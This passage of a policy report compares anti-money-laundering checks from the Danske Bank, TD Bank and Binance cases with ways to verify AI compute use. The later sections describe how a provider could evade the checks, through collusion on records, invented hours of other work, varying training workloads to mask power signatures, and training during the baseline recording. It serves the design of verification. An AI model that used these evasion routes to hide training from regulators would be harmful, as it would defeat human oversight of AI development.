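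Danske Bank's Estonian branch told its first American correspondent bank that its British customers were active companies that filed proper returns. The whistleblower Howard Wilkinson found several that had moved millions of dollars through the branch while declaring no income or assets to the British company register. The American bank could see company names in the payments, so it could have looked up some of them in the register too. The Russian central bank had made a similar comparison in 2007, when it warned that customers were paying for goods that never crossed a border.

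An employee of the American bank discovered that the branch had kept serving the owners of companies it claimed to have dropped, and began asking the branch to confirm in writing that it had dropped the owner too. This helps if the branch is careless but does little if it is dishonest, because the confirmation comes from the same branch that lied in the first place.

### Alarms for too few reports

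An authority can estimate how many reports a firm of a given size should file and investigate if it files far fewer. Binance filed none, so any such check would have caught it, but only if Binance had been on the list of firms that should report. It had never registered, so the authorities would have had to compile the list from other sources, such as trading volumes.

TD Bank filed enough reports to look normal. An alarm could have caught it only by checking each type of payment separately. For example, the bank had 300 million Zelle transactions but reported few of them. Danske Bank's Estonian branch gave a clearer signal, since Estonia's Financial Intelligence Unit asked about far more of the branch's foreign customers than the branch reported.

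Alarms for too few reports work badly when reports are rare. If a firm should file ten reports a year on average, and the events behind them are independent, a year with no reports would happen by chance about once in 22,000 years. If the average is three, as it might be for a cloud provider with a few very large customers, an honest provider would have a year with no reports about once in 20 years. An alarm also tempts firms to file worthless reports to stay above the expected number.

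### Insiders, monitors and custodians

All three firms had employees who knew that something was wrong. Danske took almost four years to tell the authorities about Wilkinson's warnings. A scheme that encouraged him to go directly to a regulator, and protected him if he did, could have prevented that delay. He had reason to want protection, because in May 2014 a member of Danske's business banking group accused him of seeking whistleblower status to cover his own offences.

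Rewards can make a tip worth the risk, and American law already provides for them in money-laundering cases. A 10 percent reward would have been about $76 million for someone whose tip led to TD Bank's $757 million payment to FinCEN.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) counts whistleblower programmes among the simplest ways to check AI companies, but warns that their success depends on the number and loyalty of accomplices. If each person who knows has an independent 5 percent chance of telling the authorities, the chance that at least one does is 64 percent with 20 people and 23 percent with five. Many of TD's branch employees understood what Sze was doing, but far fewer people knew how little the software covered.

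A standing monitor works inside the firm and reports to the authorities. Monitors normally arrive after a penalty, so they could not have caught the original failures. If one had been at Binance in 2018, it would soon have noticed that the company filed no reports. Binance pays for its present monitor, which could give the monitor a reason to be lenient, but FinCEN's order bars Binance from employing the monitor for at least two years after the monitorship ends. In the evidence from other companies, violations fall while a monitor is present and return when it leaves.

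Independent custody means that a third party stores copies of the records as the firm creates them, which prevents the firm from withholding or destroying them. For much of the period FinCEN examined, staff at Binance.us could not get important data about their own company without going through Binance employees in China, even when American regulators had asked for it. A custodian in the United States would have solved that problem.

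A custodian could also have helped Danske's head office in Copenhagen. In July 2013 executives in Estonia discussed how to "camouflage" the foreign business from head office, and one wrote that appearances mattered more than the true state of the business. But a custodian cannot supply an owner's name that the branch never recorded, and it gives hackers another place to steal data from.

| Check | Binance | TD Bank | Danske Bank Estonia |
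|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Yes, if the sample included email-only accounts | Yes for the software, unlikely for Sze's cash reports | Yes, as outside auditors showed in 2014 |
| Matching | Yes, against the blockchain | Partly, against camera footage | Yes, against company registers |
| Alarm for few reports | Yes, if the authorities had listed Binance | Only by type of payment | Probably |
| Whistleblowers | Possible, since staff and contractors knew | More likely for Sze than for the software | Yes, if the warning had reached a regulator |
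| Standing monitor | Yes, with full access | Probably, though TD put off its examiners for years | Only with access to the branch's files |
| Independent custody | Prevents withholding, but cannot supply missing names | Little use, since the ledgers survived | Opens the files, but cannot supply missing owners |

Sampling and matching are the best of these checks, and both are ordinary methods. They would have caught the failures because they do not rely on the firm to choose the evidence.

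### Logs that reveal later changes

A tamper-evident log makes it hard to rewrite old records secretly. It uses a hash, a short code calculated from a piece of text. The same text always gives the same hash, but changing one character gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find a second text with the same hash.

A cloud provider could keep such a log of its customers' use. The hashes here are invented and much shorter than real ones:

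| Entry | Record | Hash of the entry before | Hash of this entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | March 1, customer A, 40,000 chips, 24 hours | none | 7f3a |
| 2 | March 2, customer A, 40,000 chips, 24 hours | 7f3a | b21c |
| 3 | March 3, customer A, 40,000 chips, 24 hours | b21c | 90de |

It works as follows:

1. The provider writes the first entry and calculates its hash, 7f3a.
2. It copies 7f3a into the second entry and calculates a hash of the whole entry, including the copied code.
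3. It does the same for every later entry, so each hash depends on everything before it.
4. At the end of each day, it sends the latest hash to a regulator.

Suppose a manager later changes the first entry to 4,000 chips. Its hash is no longer 7f3a, so it does not match the hash stored in the second entry. The manager can recalculate all the later hashes, but the last one will then differ from the 90de that the regulator already has. Without the fourth step, the provider could rewrite the whole log undetected.

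The regulator learns nothing about the customer from the hash, so this method combines well with private retention. It could have helped at Binance, where a manager had American users' country code changed to "UNKWN". If the original codes had been in such a log, an examiner would have seen that someone had altered them.

But a tamper-evident log preserves false entries too. In May 2021 a large Binance customer could not enter its founder's American passport, because the form did not offer the United States as a country. A Binance employee told the customer to choose another country, such as the Cayman Islands, and the log would have preserved that false answer. The log also cannot reveal missing entries, so it would not have shown that Sze's name was missing from TD's cash reports or that owners were missing from Danske's files.

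### Matching records of computing power

Suppose a data centre has 40,000 AI chips and one developer uses all of them for 90 days. That is 40,000 × 90 × 24, or 86.4 million chip-hours. If each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and runs at 40 percent of that speed, the total is about 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations. At $2 per chip-hour, the invoice is about $173 million.

The provider reports that the developer used only 20,000 accelerators and that the rest stood idle. This would put the training run at 6.2 × 10²⁵ operations, below a 10²⁶ threshold. Suppose also that each working accelerator needs 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of servers and cooling, and ignore the smaller amount that idle ones use:

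| Record | Who else has it | If the report were true | What the record shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice | The developer | $86 million | $173 million |
| Electricity | The power company | 60 gigawatt-hours | 121 gigawatt-hours |
| Chip sales | The manufacturer | At least 20,000 chips | 40,000 chips |

The invoice and the electricity bill directly contradict the report. The sales record does not, because a provider may own chips that it isn't using, but an inspector can use the record to determine how many chips to ask about.

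A cleverer provider would claim that other customers used the remaining chips. The electricity bill would then match that claim, and an inspector would have to ask who those customers were. Researchers call it compute accounting when a provider has to explain what all its chips were doing. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a version in which verified receipts for every job, and for idle chips, must add up to the data centre's full capacity.

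The provider needs to account for only some of the hours. A run of 10²⁶ operations takes 69.4 million accelerator-hours at 40 percent of full speed. If the provider can prove that more than 17 million of the 86.4 million hours went to other work, too few remain for a reportable run. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes this kind of test, with a registry in which operators record what is running.

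By the same arithmetic, a cheat would need to invent only 17 million hours of other work, with about $34 million in invoices. The result also depends on the assumed speed. A developer who reached 50 percent would need only 55.6 million hours, so the provider would have to account for almost 31 million hours of other work.

Collusion can defeat each of these comparisons:

- The provider and the developer can agree on a false invoice and book the rest of the payment as something else. This is easiest if one owns part of the other, and a provider that trains its own model may have no invoice at all.
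- The power company has little reason to lie for an AI developer, but a provider that generates its own electricity controls that record too.
- A manufacturer could hide a sale, or the provider could buy chips secondhand or from smugglers.

The provider would need help from several companies to defeat all three checks, so more people would know and might reveal it. But even if the records agreed on the amount of computing, the report could still name the wrong developer if the order came through a reseller.

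### Measuring the chips from outside

An electricity bill cannot show what the chips were calculating. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that climate simulations and financial modelling can use power much as AI training does. When the paper appeared in April, no published study had measured how often a power-based method would misclassify other work as training.

Two later papers begin to fill this gap. During training, thousands of chips usually calculate together and then exchange results, so a data centre's power use rises and falls in a rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a method that follows this rhythm even as its speed drifts. In simulations with a meter that took two readings a second, the method detected at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent.

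They then tried eight ways to hide the training, and the only one that worked was varying the amount of work in each cycle by extreme amounts. At its strongest, this hid the training in up to 73 percent of five-minute observations, but over a full day the detection method still caught at least 87 percent of these runs. In small-scale tests, training this way took 93 to 267 percent more computing to get equally good results. If that held for the 40,000-chip run, hiding it would add at least $160 million to its cost.

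These are simulations, and a real data centre may run many jobs at once. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) used real hardware, recording 23.4 hours of the electric current going into AI chips and training software to recognise permitted work. The software caught all 188 episodes in which an operator slipped forbidden training in between permitted jobs, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

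One false alarm is too few to establish a rate, but the rate it suggests could be too high at scale. If 40,000 accelerators each had a monitor that gave false alarms at that rate, inspectors would face about 4,500 an hour. They would have to combine the signals or raise the threshold, and the TD Bank and Bank of America cases show how much a badly chosen threshold can miss.

Baker and colleagues describe six largely separate ways of checking AI computing, including security features in the chips, devices that read the traffic between them, and interviews with staff. They caution that many of the technologies don't exist yet or haven't faced a serious attempt to defeat them. But they are concerned with a state determined to cheat, which is harder to catch than a provider whose software overlooks one data centre, as TD's overlooked most payments. Comparing the provider's records with its electricity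 bill would probably reveal that omission.

Outside measurement still requires some trust. Kimpson's software learns from a recording of permitted work. If the operator secretly trains a model during that recording, the software can treat training as normal and never flag it. An inspector would therefore have to know what the chips were running during the recording.
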